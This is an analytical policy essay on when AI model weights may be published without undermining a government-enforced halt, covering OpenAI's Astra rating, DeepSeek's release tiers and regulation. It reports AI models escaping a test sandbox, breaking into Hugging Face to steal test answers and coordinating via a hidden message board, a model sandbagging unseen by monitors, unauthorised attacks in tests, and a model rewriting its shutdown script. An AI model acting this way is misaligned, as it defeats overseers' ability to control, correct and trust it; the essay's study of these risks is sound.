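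The next developer compares its model with the new one and also finds a difference of 10 percent. After eight such releases, or 16 months at one release every two months, the multiplier is about 3.9 and the breakout time is 2.8 years, less than the three years that governments wanted. Each assessor was right that the release they assessed changed little, but none was responsible for the total. The real process could well be faster, because developers use open models to help build the next ones, and a comparison of capabilities on release day leaves that out.

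Predictions about rivals cause a similar problem. Suppose two companies are each about to publish a model, and each argues that its release is harmless because the other's is coming anyway. Each may be right about the other, and both models come out, even though a rule binding both companies would have stopped them. An assessor who cares about a halt should count models that people have already downloaded, but not future models that the halt or a shared rule would prevent.

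A shutdown regime would need a fixed limit on what the public can do with all available models together. The assessor would calculate the breakout time with the new model public and compare it with the time governments need, rather than with last month's breakout time. The limit would have to apply in every country with a capable developer, because an American rule would not have stopped Moonshot from publishing K3. If public models are already over the limit, withholding another of the same strength won't fix that. Governments would then have to restrict chips further or accept a shorter breakout time, but they would still have reason to stop a stronger model, which would shorten the breakout time again.

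## What OpenAI did when a model reached its Critical level

OpenAI first rated a model at its Critical level, the second test on Barnett and Scher's list, in 2026. On September 1 it announced that its new model, Astra, was Critical for cybersecurity, and two days later it began releasing Astra to customers. A government that adopted the level as a limit on proliferation would be using it in a way OpenAI never has.

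### The tests for cyberattacks and biology

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model, with tools but without human help, can find zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks of all severity levels that exploit them. The second is that the model, given only a general goal, can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target.

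In biology and chemistry, a model is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new pathogen in the class that American health authorities consider most dangerous. It is also Critical if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can produce a biological threat from start to finish with no human involved. The High level covers models that could help people with basic training make weapons that already exist.

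OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model that reaches its High level. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model, because an insider could misuse it or the model could act against instructions. OpenAI promised to halt development at this level, but not to withhold the model from release. Its Safety Advisory Group can recommend release once it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

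### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a locked-down environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, reports that they used a zero-day vulnerability to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers.

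Three outside experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached the Critical threshold. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the break-in didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought the models met the threshold on a plain reading, but he considered this debatable because the framework mentions zero-days "of all severity levels" and might require an attack that takes deep control of an operating system. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating.

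The break-in seems to fit the second condition better than the first. The models planned and carried out an attack in several stages, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. It is harder to say whether Hugging Face counts as a well-protected target or whether the attack was of a new kind. OpenAI has never publicly rated either model Critical. It placed Sol at High and later called Astra the first model at the upper level.

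OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had underestimated what the model could do. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company failed to act on several earlier signs of models breaking out of test environments. OpenAI commissioned an independent analysis from the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, but asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune (2026). Their 91-page report describes how the agents used a secret message board to coordinate the attack.

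OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the September announcement, says that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, OpenAI had better safeguards on its customers' use of the models than on its own tests. A capability threshold that triggers safeguards only after the company recognises that a model is dangerous doesn't help much in the weeks before, when people inside the company are already running it.

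### "Cannot rule out" as a standard of proof

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. It had reached this view the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI paused work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, strengthened protection of the weights, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

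After a round of tests, the Safety Advisory Group can normally find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research. Under the "cannot rule out" standard, OpenAI kept testing Astra while applying stricter safeguards, as if the model had already crossed the threshold. This standard puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the model is below the threshold. It suits an open release, which a developer can't reverse. It also led OpenAI to apply the first safeguards 25 days before it confirmed the rating in September.

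OpenAI did not apply the same standard to every capability. It rated Astra below High for self-improvement partly because the model scored 78 percent on a test of debugging research experiments, below the level OpenAI had chosen as a sign of High capability. OpenAI also found that Astra, when told to do badly on a capability test and hide it, could usually do so without its monitors noticing. The company concluded that it would probably not catch such behaviour reliably. Because Astra was following instructions, this is not evidence that it held back on its own. Even so, someone who applied "cannot rule out" strictly would have trouble ruling out High self-improvement.

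The "cannot rule out" standard may also have been easy for OpenAI to accept because the consequences were mild. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on August 10 that the company still intended to release Astra, and the release began 27 days after the first announcement. If the standard meant that a company could never publish its model, the company would have a strong reason to demand proof first. A release rule that uses this standard should therefore leave the judgment to someone outside the company.

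### What OpenAI paused

On August 18, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It now isolated software written by its models from the internet and the rest of its systems. It also required monitoring for all training and testing in which models as capable as Sol used tools. The monitoring took about 20 percent as much computing power as the model use it monitored. OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. In the most serious cases, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

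*Path to Astra* links the two-week pause to the Hugging Face break-in and says that it affected only "certain frontier training", though news reports attributed it to Astra. Smaller runs continued afterwards. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, four days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical.

Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI slowed down, but not that it kept its promise to halt development. The promise lapses once OpenAI has specified a Critical standard for safeguards, and none of its announcements gives a date for that. *Path to Astra* describes the risks that such safeguards must cover, from malicious users and from the model itself, but it was published when Astra was nearly ready for release. OpenAI also rated Astra under the old framework, although it had planned to update the framework first.

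Even this pause may be hard to repeat. Anthropic dropped a similar pledge in February, arguing that if one company stops while its rivals race ahead, the world becomes less safe. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* doubted that OpenAI's pause would last under the same commercial pressure.

### How strong the evidence was

OpenAI's best evidence came from experiments on software in everyday use. Its experts gave Astra the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. They stated a goal and supervised for safety, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the work.

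In the first experiment, Astra had to take over a computer through its web browser. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then realised that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. In the second experiment, Astra found several unknown flaws in an operating system and, within 12 hours, used one to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

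Benchmark scores were less informative. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in browser code into attacks, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August 2026. Astra did much better than Sol on these too, and it also found and used two zero-days.

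Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* comes to a somewhat different conclusion. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, gave Astra 226 challenges on real systems with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for Sol, and found zero-days in a widely used database and a modern phone. But it solved none of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". Both of OpenAI's Critical conditions require success against well-protected systems.

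The difference may come from effort, since OpenAI let as many as 64 agents work for more than a day, or from what each company counts as hardened. OpenAI's definition also requires success against "many" systems, while the expert experiments OpenAI describes cover one browser and one operating system. Astra is clearly much more capable than Sol. Whether Astra strictly meets the first condition is a judgment call, and OpenAI was right to err on the side of caution.

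In biology, OpenAI treated Astra as High but not Critical. It used four tests of biological design, such as predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, and Astra did not reach the Critical threshold on any of them. Astra came closest on a test about the shells of a virus used in gene therapy, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI calls its thresholds preliminary, and based those for the three newest tests partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. All four tests concern design, so they provide little evidence about the second condition, whether a model can do the laboratory work by itself.

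### Who tested Astra from outside

OpenAI let several outside organisations test Astra before its release. SecureBio covered biology and Irregular covered cybersecurity. Four private companies looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a safety lab, tested how Astra behaves. Astra's system card reports no outside test of the model's ability to do AI research. The LessWrong critic found the same gap in the card for GPT-5.5.

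The outside testers had limited time. Apollo had three days and could read Astra's reasoning on only two of them. It found that Astra rarely falsified data in a simulated research task. But Astra often mentioned being tested, so Apollo did not consider the low rate substantial evidence of good behaviour. The UK institute could not complete its tests of how well monitors catch Astra when it works as an agent.

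OpenAI calls Astra its "most aligned model to date". In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never attacked the surrounding systems, while Sol tried to in 56 percent of cases. The UK AI Security Institute's results were less reassuring. In simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet. Later in September, the institute reported that Astra made such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so it is unclear whether it would do the same in reality.

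### The terms of release

OpenAI released Astra only as a hosted model. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), organisations in the Daybreak Access programme got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow within days. OpenAI limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned wider access for defenders it had vetted, under a setting called Daybreak Blue.

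Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to write a working demonstration of an attack with ordinary access, and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue. Members have to verify their identity and turn on stronger account security. OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions when it uses tools, and can usually stop a task that looks dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that these checks may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

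No safeguard is reliable enough alone. In a test of hacking jailbreaks, which OpenAI ran without its other protections, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the prompts, up from 59 percent for Sol, so about one in twelve still succeeded. With hosted access, that failure rate is acceptable because a separate system checks the answers and OpenAI can ban an account that keeps trying.

### What an open release would remove

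When the model reached the Critical level, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and restricted access. Nearly all of these measures depend on OpenAI keeping the weights private. The table shows what would happen to each measure if the weights became public.

| Safeguard on Astra | Where it operates | After an open release |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse harmful requests | In the weights | Anyone with the weights can train it away |
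| Systems that check and block answers | OpenAI's servers | Gone |
| Monitoring for unauthorised actions | OpenAI's servers | Gone |
| Identity checks and account bans | Customer accounts | Gone |
| Encryption and access controls on the weights | OpenAI's systems | Pointless |

OpenAI's framework suggests three arguments that malicious users cannot cause severe harm with a model: the model withstands attempts to get around its refusals, monitoring will catch abusers in time, or only trustworthy people have access. None of these arguments would hold for a downloadable model with Astra's abilities. The framework does not explicitly forbid publishing such a model, but if the Safety Advisory Group followed the framework, it could hardly approve publication.

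A rule that no developer may publish a Critical model would therefore go further than OpenAI's framework but would be consistent with what OpenAI did with Astra. It would not restrict hosted access. But it would soon have to bind other developers too. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, an open model about as good as Astra at hacking would appear between January and April 2027.

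### Why hacking ability matters to a halt

A rule based only on research uplift would have allowed Astra's release with open weights. But a model that excels at hacking could undermine a shutdown regime even if it were useless for AI research.

A public hacking model that contributes nothing to AI research could still speed up a secret project, most directly by helping it steal a better model. During a halt, companies or governments would still hold the weights of their strongest models, which may be well ahead of anything public. In the earlier example, a secret project working at a fifth of a leading laboratory's pace needed 20 years to reach danger without help from public models. If the project used the hacking model to steal a closed model that was two years of normal progress from danger, and the stolen model made the project's progress five times faster, it would need only 2 / (0.2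 × 5) = 2 years.

A violator could also try to disable the monitoring. Inspectors would rely partly on software to record what declared chips are doing, and a project that could falsify those records might train a forbidden model undetected. OpenAI describes a similar danger to itself in its framework, where it lists attacks on its infrastructure among the possible results of Critical cyber capability and warns that a model able to get past its monitoring could leave the company unable to track other risks.

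The evidence that models can break into ordinary networks is now strong because it includes real incidents. One is the Hugging Face case. The UK AI Security Institute also found that an agent had acted without permission against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions.

The evidence about well-guarded targets is weaker. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that two earlier models completed a simulated attack on a company's network, but the network had no active defences. OpenAI may have run the closest test of a laboratory's own protections when it gave models 22 targets that resembled software from its internal systems. Astra broke 10 of them and Sol broke one. OpenAI points out that an attacker who broke such a program would still face further barriers. No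 public test has shown a model stealing a frontier system's weights or defeating the kind of monitoring a treaty would use, which nobody has yet built at scale.

Governments enforcing a halt would have such models too, and could use them to find and repair flaws in their monitoring before a violator found them. Hosted access like Daybreak Blue would let them do this without making the models available to the violator. They could also rely less on software, since an inspector who counts chips in person or a switch that cuts a building's power is much harder to hack than a log file. Model weights are harder to protect, because a thief needs to succeed only once and the owner may never discover the theft.

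## Turning the results into a release decision

OpenAI wrote its framework mainly for models that it hosts, and it gives little guidance on when a company should withhold a model's weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek addressed that question on December 3, 2026, in a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. The Chinese news report *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the most detailed account of it.

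It is unclear whether the policy still applies. According to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), the document was gone from DeepSeek's website by December 4. The article gives no reason and relies on copies readers had saved. A day later, ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) still treated the policy as current. Even if DeepSeek has dropped it, few other developers of open models have written down when they would withhold one.

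### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek approves hosted access and open weights separately, so it can put a model on its website without publishing the weights. It tests each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. If it plans to publish the weights, it repeats the tests with its servers' safety filters turned off, because people who download a model don't get them.

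In each area, DeepSeek compares the model with the strongest open models and the leading closed ones, then assigns a tier. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) notes that general rankings do not affect the tier. A model that is mediocre overall can therefore still reach the top tier for hacking.

| Tier | How the model compares in one risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
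| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open model | Ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open model, but below the closed frontier | Red-line analysis, safeguards, tests without filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | The committee's approval and a red-line analysis that shows a recorded safety margin |

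DeepSeek has five red lines, or outcomes it treats as unacceptable, which it took from a framework by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. To judge how close a model comes to a red line, DeepSeek considers where people will run the model, who might misuse it and which abilities would make the harm possible. If the remaining risk is too high, the company can delay the release, choose another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

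The lowest tier works as a test of marginal risk. An L1 model is weaker than something people can already download, so publishing it usually adds little risk. But if it can run on a few untracked chips while the strongest open model needs a registered cluster, the L1 model could be more useful to a secret project trying to evade a halt.

A larger problem is that the tiers shift as competing models improve. Suppose the best open model doubles the pace of AI research and the best closed model quadruples it. A new open model that triples the pace would be L2. If the best closed model later multiplies the pace by six, an open model that multiplies it by five would also be L2. DeepSeek would do a red-line analysis both times, but it demands a recorded margin only from models that match the closed frontier. A developer that stays a few months behind might never have to record one, even after frontier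 models have become dangerous.

DeepSeek partly addresses this by requiring its assessors to record a release's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. That record would reveal risk that builds up over a long series of small steps, but it helps only if the committee acts on the total.

### The recorded margin

DeepSeek doesn't give a size or unit for the L3 margin. ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits and does not commit to publishing its full analysis. 程 considers measuring the margin one of the problems the whole industry still has to solve. Bengio and colleagues found that company frameworks differ in the buffers they leave between test results and thresholds.

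Outsiders can't tell whether a developer has left a margin unless the developer publishes it. DeepSeek could publish the main numbers without helping an attacker: the upper end of its estimate, the gain it expects from later modification, and the period that gain covers. Critics could then check within a year whether the margin was big enough.

The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts, but they have no guaranteed seat. DeepSeek also separates the teams that test models from those that manage releases. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, thinks it remains to be seen whether companies in such a competitive market will keep promises like these when safety conflicts with business.

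### Whether AI research ability counts

DeepSeek's policy partly covers AI research ability. The company defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably guide, modify or shut down a model. 赵 lists self-improvement and autonomously creating or improving AI systems among the behaviours this covers. A model that could build its own successor would therefore need a red-line analysis if it matched the best open models. A model that makes human researchers five times as productive might not, since people would still be in charge of it, although Barnett and Scher worry about both kinds of model.

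DeepSeek's testing method is also poorly suited to research uplift. DeepSeek tests what a model can do, whether the model tends to do it, and whether safeguards reduce the risk enough. Testing for tendency makes sense for deception, because a model that can deceive people but rarely does so is less dangerous than one that often does. But tendency hardly matters for research uplift, since an obedient model will help with an experiment when a user asks.

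One of the tests behind the policy examined whether a model would interfere with its own shutdown. Concordia AI ran it as part of an assessment of V4 Pro that DeepSeek had commissioned, and the results were published about a week before the policy. The model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40 percent of cases without DeepSeek's filters and in 12 percent with them. That is a reason for caution about open release, but it isn't evidence about whether governments could halt AI development, since even a perfectly obedient model might make that impossible.

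### Degrees of openness

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers of access instead of a choice between open and closed. Most models would remain freely available. A model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value would go only to researchers whose identity and credentials the developer has checked, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank control who may use their records. Others could work with the model in a sandbox, where they could run experiments without getting the weights.

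They want government AI safety institutes to set the thresholds, with help from specialists in fields such as biology and chemistry. They give no numbers. Their main examples of danger are weapons, cyberattacks and infrastructure failures, so their proposal, too, would need a separate threshold for AI research.

Checking researchers' credentials helps prevent misuse more than it helps enforce a halt. It can keep a model from a terrorist, but a halt also has to bind respectable laboratories, which would easily pass the check. Each approved download also creates another copy that someone could steal. Sandboxes work better for a halt because the host can close them when it begins. However, researchers may not be able to retrain the whole model in a sandbox, or examine it without the developer watching.

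Tse and colleagues' framework for open models sorts releases into zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights if even a modified version would pose an acceptable risk. In the yellow zone, the developer stages or restricts access, and in the red zone it suspends the release. The thresholds also depend on how well society can withstand the harm, so a model could be too dangerous to release in one year and acceptable in another. A threshold derived from a halt works the same way, with chip controls and inspections providing the resilience.

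### Who can stop a release

None of these proposals binds a developer who ignores it. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Anthropic warned that its Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction and kept the weights closed, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that did better on combined benchmarks. Those benchmarks were general, so R1 may have been less useful for weapons, but no common rule required anyone to check.

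In China, the government could probably stop a domestic company from publishing weights, but no published rule specifies a level of capability at which it would. China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover both open and closed models, and mostly concern content, intellectual property and users' rights. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that observers have predicted since January 2025 that the government would force developers to close their models, yet open releases have continued. The government has also given open models substantial support, although *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) says there is no guarantee that this will last.

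The signs of tiered control in China come mostly from companies. Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners first, then offered wider access, and finally published the weights. Alibaba and Tencent have announced steps to reduce their advanced models' hacking abilities, according to 观察者网. These measures address misuse, especially hacking. Only DeepSeek's definition of loss of control comes close to covering AI research, and none of the companies is known to test whether a halt would still work.

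The United States has moved from almost no rules to improvised ones. In mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable American framework for open-weight models. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned 19 days later. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

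Anthropic could withdraw its models because it hosted them. If it had published the weights, the same order would have come too late, so the 30-day window matters more for open release than any other part of the American system. The criteria remain secret, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials test for AI research uplift or consider how a release would affect a future halt.

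The European Union has clearer legal powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act exempts open models from some duties unless it classes them as posing systemic risk. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before publishing a model. If the Commission acts afterwards, it can punish the company and stop European firms from offering the model, but it can't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

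The Act's voluntary code of practice includes loss of control among the risks developers should assess, and defines it in nearly the same words as DeepSeek does. A developer that follows the code therefore has to consider whether its model could create or improve AI systems autonomously. The code sets no limit on research uplift and doesn't address a halt.

| Authority | Can it stop an open release in advance? | Does it test for AI research uplift? | Does it test whether a halt would still work? |
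|---|---|---|---|
| China | Probably, but no published rule says when | No known test | No known test |
| United States | Perhaps, through early access and pressure on the company | Criteria are secret | Criteria are secret |
| European Union | Only indirectly, through the threat of fines and market restrictions | Partly, as a source of loss of control | No |

None of the three can protect a halt alone, because a model published in one country is available in all of them.

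### Who has to prove what

A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model that people found could produce child sexual abuse material. Its hosts eventually took it down, but copies still circulate. A developer that wrongly withholds a model can still publish the weights later. This difference is the main argument for making the developer prove that a release is safe, rather than making critics prove that it is dangerous.

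How much proof to demand depends on what is at stake. Let B be the benefit of publishing a model that turns out to be harmless, L the loss if it turns out to make a halt unworkable, and p the chance that it does. If the decision is final, publishing is better when

(1 − p) × B > p × L, or p < B / (B + L).

If the loss L would be 19 times the benefit B, the developer should publish only if p, the probability of that loss, is below 5 percent. The developer can also wait. Suppose that waiting six months reduces the benefit by a tenth and settles whether publishing would cause the loss. Publishing now is then better only when (1 − p) × 0.1B > p × L, which requires p to be below about 0.5 percent, so even a 1 percent chance of the loss would justify waiting.

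That result depends on the assessor having an answer by the end of the wait. If the assessor is just as unsure after six months, the delay has lost some of the benefit of release and gained nothing, and ten such delays would lose all of it. This is a good reason to ask, before refusing to release a model, what new evidence could change the decision and when it will arrive.

L also has to include the chance that governments will attempt a halt that would otherwise succeed. If that chance is one in ten, losing the halt would have to be 190 times worse than losing the benefit for the 5 percent limit to apply. Much of the disagreement about open weights is about how large that chance is. On this argument alone, someone who thinks a halt will never happen should set L near zero and publish, while someone who thinks a halt may prevent extinction will need only slight evidence to refuse.

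B is uncertain too. Özcan and colleagues concede that research on the economic value of advanced open-weight models is limited. They cite an estimate that ordinary open-source software will add about 2.2 percent to world economic output in the long run. But not releasing a single model would lose only a small part of any such gain, since earlier open models would still be available.

Refusals can also become a habit. Everyone will know who approved a published model that causes a disaster, but nobody will be able to name the many hospitals and universities that a withheld model could have helped. An assessor who wants to avoid blame will therefore refuse too often, and a company that sells hosted access may be happy with that. A refusal also can't be fully reversed, because publishing the model a year later doesn't recover the benefits lost in that year, and by then there may be little demand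 for it.

Özcan and colleagues would open a model only with credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated. Brooks would allow release by default and restrict it only on good evidence of serious risk. DeepSeek's tiers fall between the two, because the company expects to publish an L1 model and withhold an L3 one. Changing the default as models get stronger seems right, since demanding an eleven-week study of a model that can't finish an hour's research task would be wasteful. The default for a halt, however, should depend on the breakout time rather than the model's rank among its competitors.

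The developer knows the most about its own model, so it should have to show how much the model speeds up research. But it can't be expected to know how many chips a hostile state has hidden or how long inspectors would take to find them. Governments would have to supply those figures and publish at least a rough version. Without published figures, a developer couldn't predict the release decision, and officials could refuse any model by assuming a more capable violator.

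### Stages and review dates

Staged release lets a developer gather evidence before publishing a model's weights, which cannot be undone. The developer can first host the model, then let vetted outsiders work with the weights on secure machines. A few months of hosting would provide some of this evidence, such as how quickly customers with modest numbers of chips improve their own models. Outside experts could spend the same months trying to raise the hosted model's performance.

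Each stage needs a result that would stop the process. Otherwise, the stage only delays the release. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights after completing its safety evaluations. Epoch AI later found that the model could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks. The stages may have given defenders useful time, but they did not keep that ability out of the published model. For AI research, the developer could decide in advance to keep hosting the model instead of publishing its weights if customers' research speeds up by more than a set amount.

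During a hosted trial, rivals can train on the model's answers, and thieves have more time to try to steal the weights. A very long trial could spread much of the capability anyway, although only to some of the people who would have downloaded the model.

A decision not to release a model also needs a review date. The assessor could set one six months away and state what would change the verdict, such as a narrower estimate of uplift or tighter chip controls. On that date, the developer would run the tests again and someone outside the company would review the result. A missed review should not trigger automatic release, because a paperwork delay could then make the model permanently available. Letting the outside reviewer take over the case and publish the reasons for any further refusal would be safer.

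A release approval should not carry over to an updated model, even if the update looks minor. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers test a model again after any material change to its training, design, tools or method of release. They also recommend regularly reviewing whether the cumulative growth of capabilities has changed the right threshold.

### Working through one model

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer wants to publish a model, and tests put its progress multiplier at 2, with an upper bound of 3. The assessor multiplies the upper bound by a safety margin of 1.5 to allow for later improvements by outsiders, which gives 4.5. Suppose also that the most worrying violator works at a tenth of a leading laboratory's pace, and that governments want three years' warning.

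The breakout time is the distance to danger divided by the product of the violator's own pace and the multiplier. If danger is three years of normal progress away, the violator needs 3 / (0.1 × 4.5) ≈ 6.7 years, and the release passes easily. If danger is only one year away, the same violator with the same model and test results needs 1 / (0.1 × 4.5) ≈ 2.2 years, and the release fails.

An assessor who used the measured figure of 2 in the second case would get 1 / (0.1 × 2) = 5 years and approve the release. Adding only the margin for later improvements would give 3.3 years, which still passes. The refusal therefore depends on using the upper bound, which makes the developer bear the uncertainty. If further tests lowered the upper bound from 3 to 2.2, the adjusted multiplier would be 3.3 and the release would just pass. Governments could get a similar result by reducing the violator's chips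 until its pace fell from 0.1 to 0.07.

Suppose a rival model is already public. After the same adjustments, it has a multiplier of 3 and leaves a distance of 1.2 years to danger. The breakout time with the rival alone is 1.2 / (0.1 × 3) = 4 years, which is enough. Publishing the new model would shorten the distance to one year, raise the multiplier to 4.5 and cut the breakout time to 2.2 years. Its release would therefore cross the threshold, even though a similar model is already free to download. If the new model were no better than the rival and no cheaper to run, the breakout time would stay at four years and there would be little reason to refuse release.

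These calculations hold the multiplier constant, although it would rise as the violator improved its models. If it tripled by the time the violator reached dangerous capabilities, as in the earlier examples, each calculated time would be about 45 percent shorter.

| What is public | Distance to danger | Starting multiplier | Breakout time, constant multiplier | Breakout time, multiplier triples |
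|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model, danger far away | 3 years | 4.5 | 6.7 years | 3.7 years |
| New model, danger close | 1 year | 4.5 | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |
| New model, danger close, measured figure only | 1 year | 2 | 5 years | 2.7 years |
| Rival model only | 1.2 years | 3 | 4 years | 2.2 years |

The change does not alter the verdicts in the first two rows. The third row now fails, so an assessor who allowed for feedback would have refused the model in this case even without the upper bound or the margin. In the fourth row, the rival has already used up the warning time that governments wanted. Governments would have to tighten chip controls whatever the new developer did, but they would still have reason to refuse its model because it would cut the breakout time from 2.2 years to 1.2.

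The new model would have passed Barnett and Scher's fivefold limit in both cases, because its multiplier of 4.5 is below 5. If the multiplier stays constant, releasing the model is a mistake when danger is one year away, because only a multiplier of about 3.3 or less then leaves three years' warning. When danger is three years away, a multiplier of up to 10 leaves enough warning, so the fivefold limit would block a model with a multiplier of 8 even though it leaves 3.75 years. A limit of exactly five is right only if danger is 1.5 years away, or about 2.7 years away if the multiplier triples.

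Halving the distance to danger shortens the breakout time as much as doubling the multiplier does. With a constant multiplier, the new model passes if the distance is more than 1.35 years. An assessor who believes the distance is between one and three years can't rule out that the model fails, and learning more about the distance might be more useful than learning more about the model's uplift. But the developer can measure uplift before release, while a panel of forecasters would have to estimate the distance, and they will disagree.

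The distance also shrinks as public models improve. If they approach danger at twice the normal pace, the distance will fall from three years to 1.35 years in about ten months. The new model's weights would still be public, and a halt that began after that would have less than three years' warning. The approval may still have been right if later assessors can use a shared limit to refuse models that would close the remaining distance. Without such a limit, the first assessor has to estimate how close public models will be to danger when a halt might begin. If a halt might begin in a year, the distance at that pace will have fallen to about one year, and the assessor should reject the release even though it passed easily at three years.
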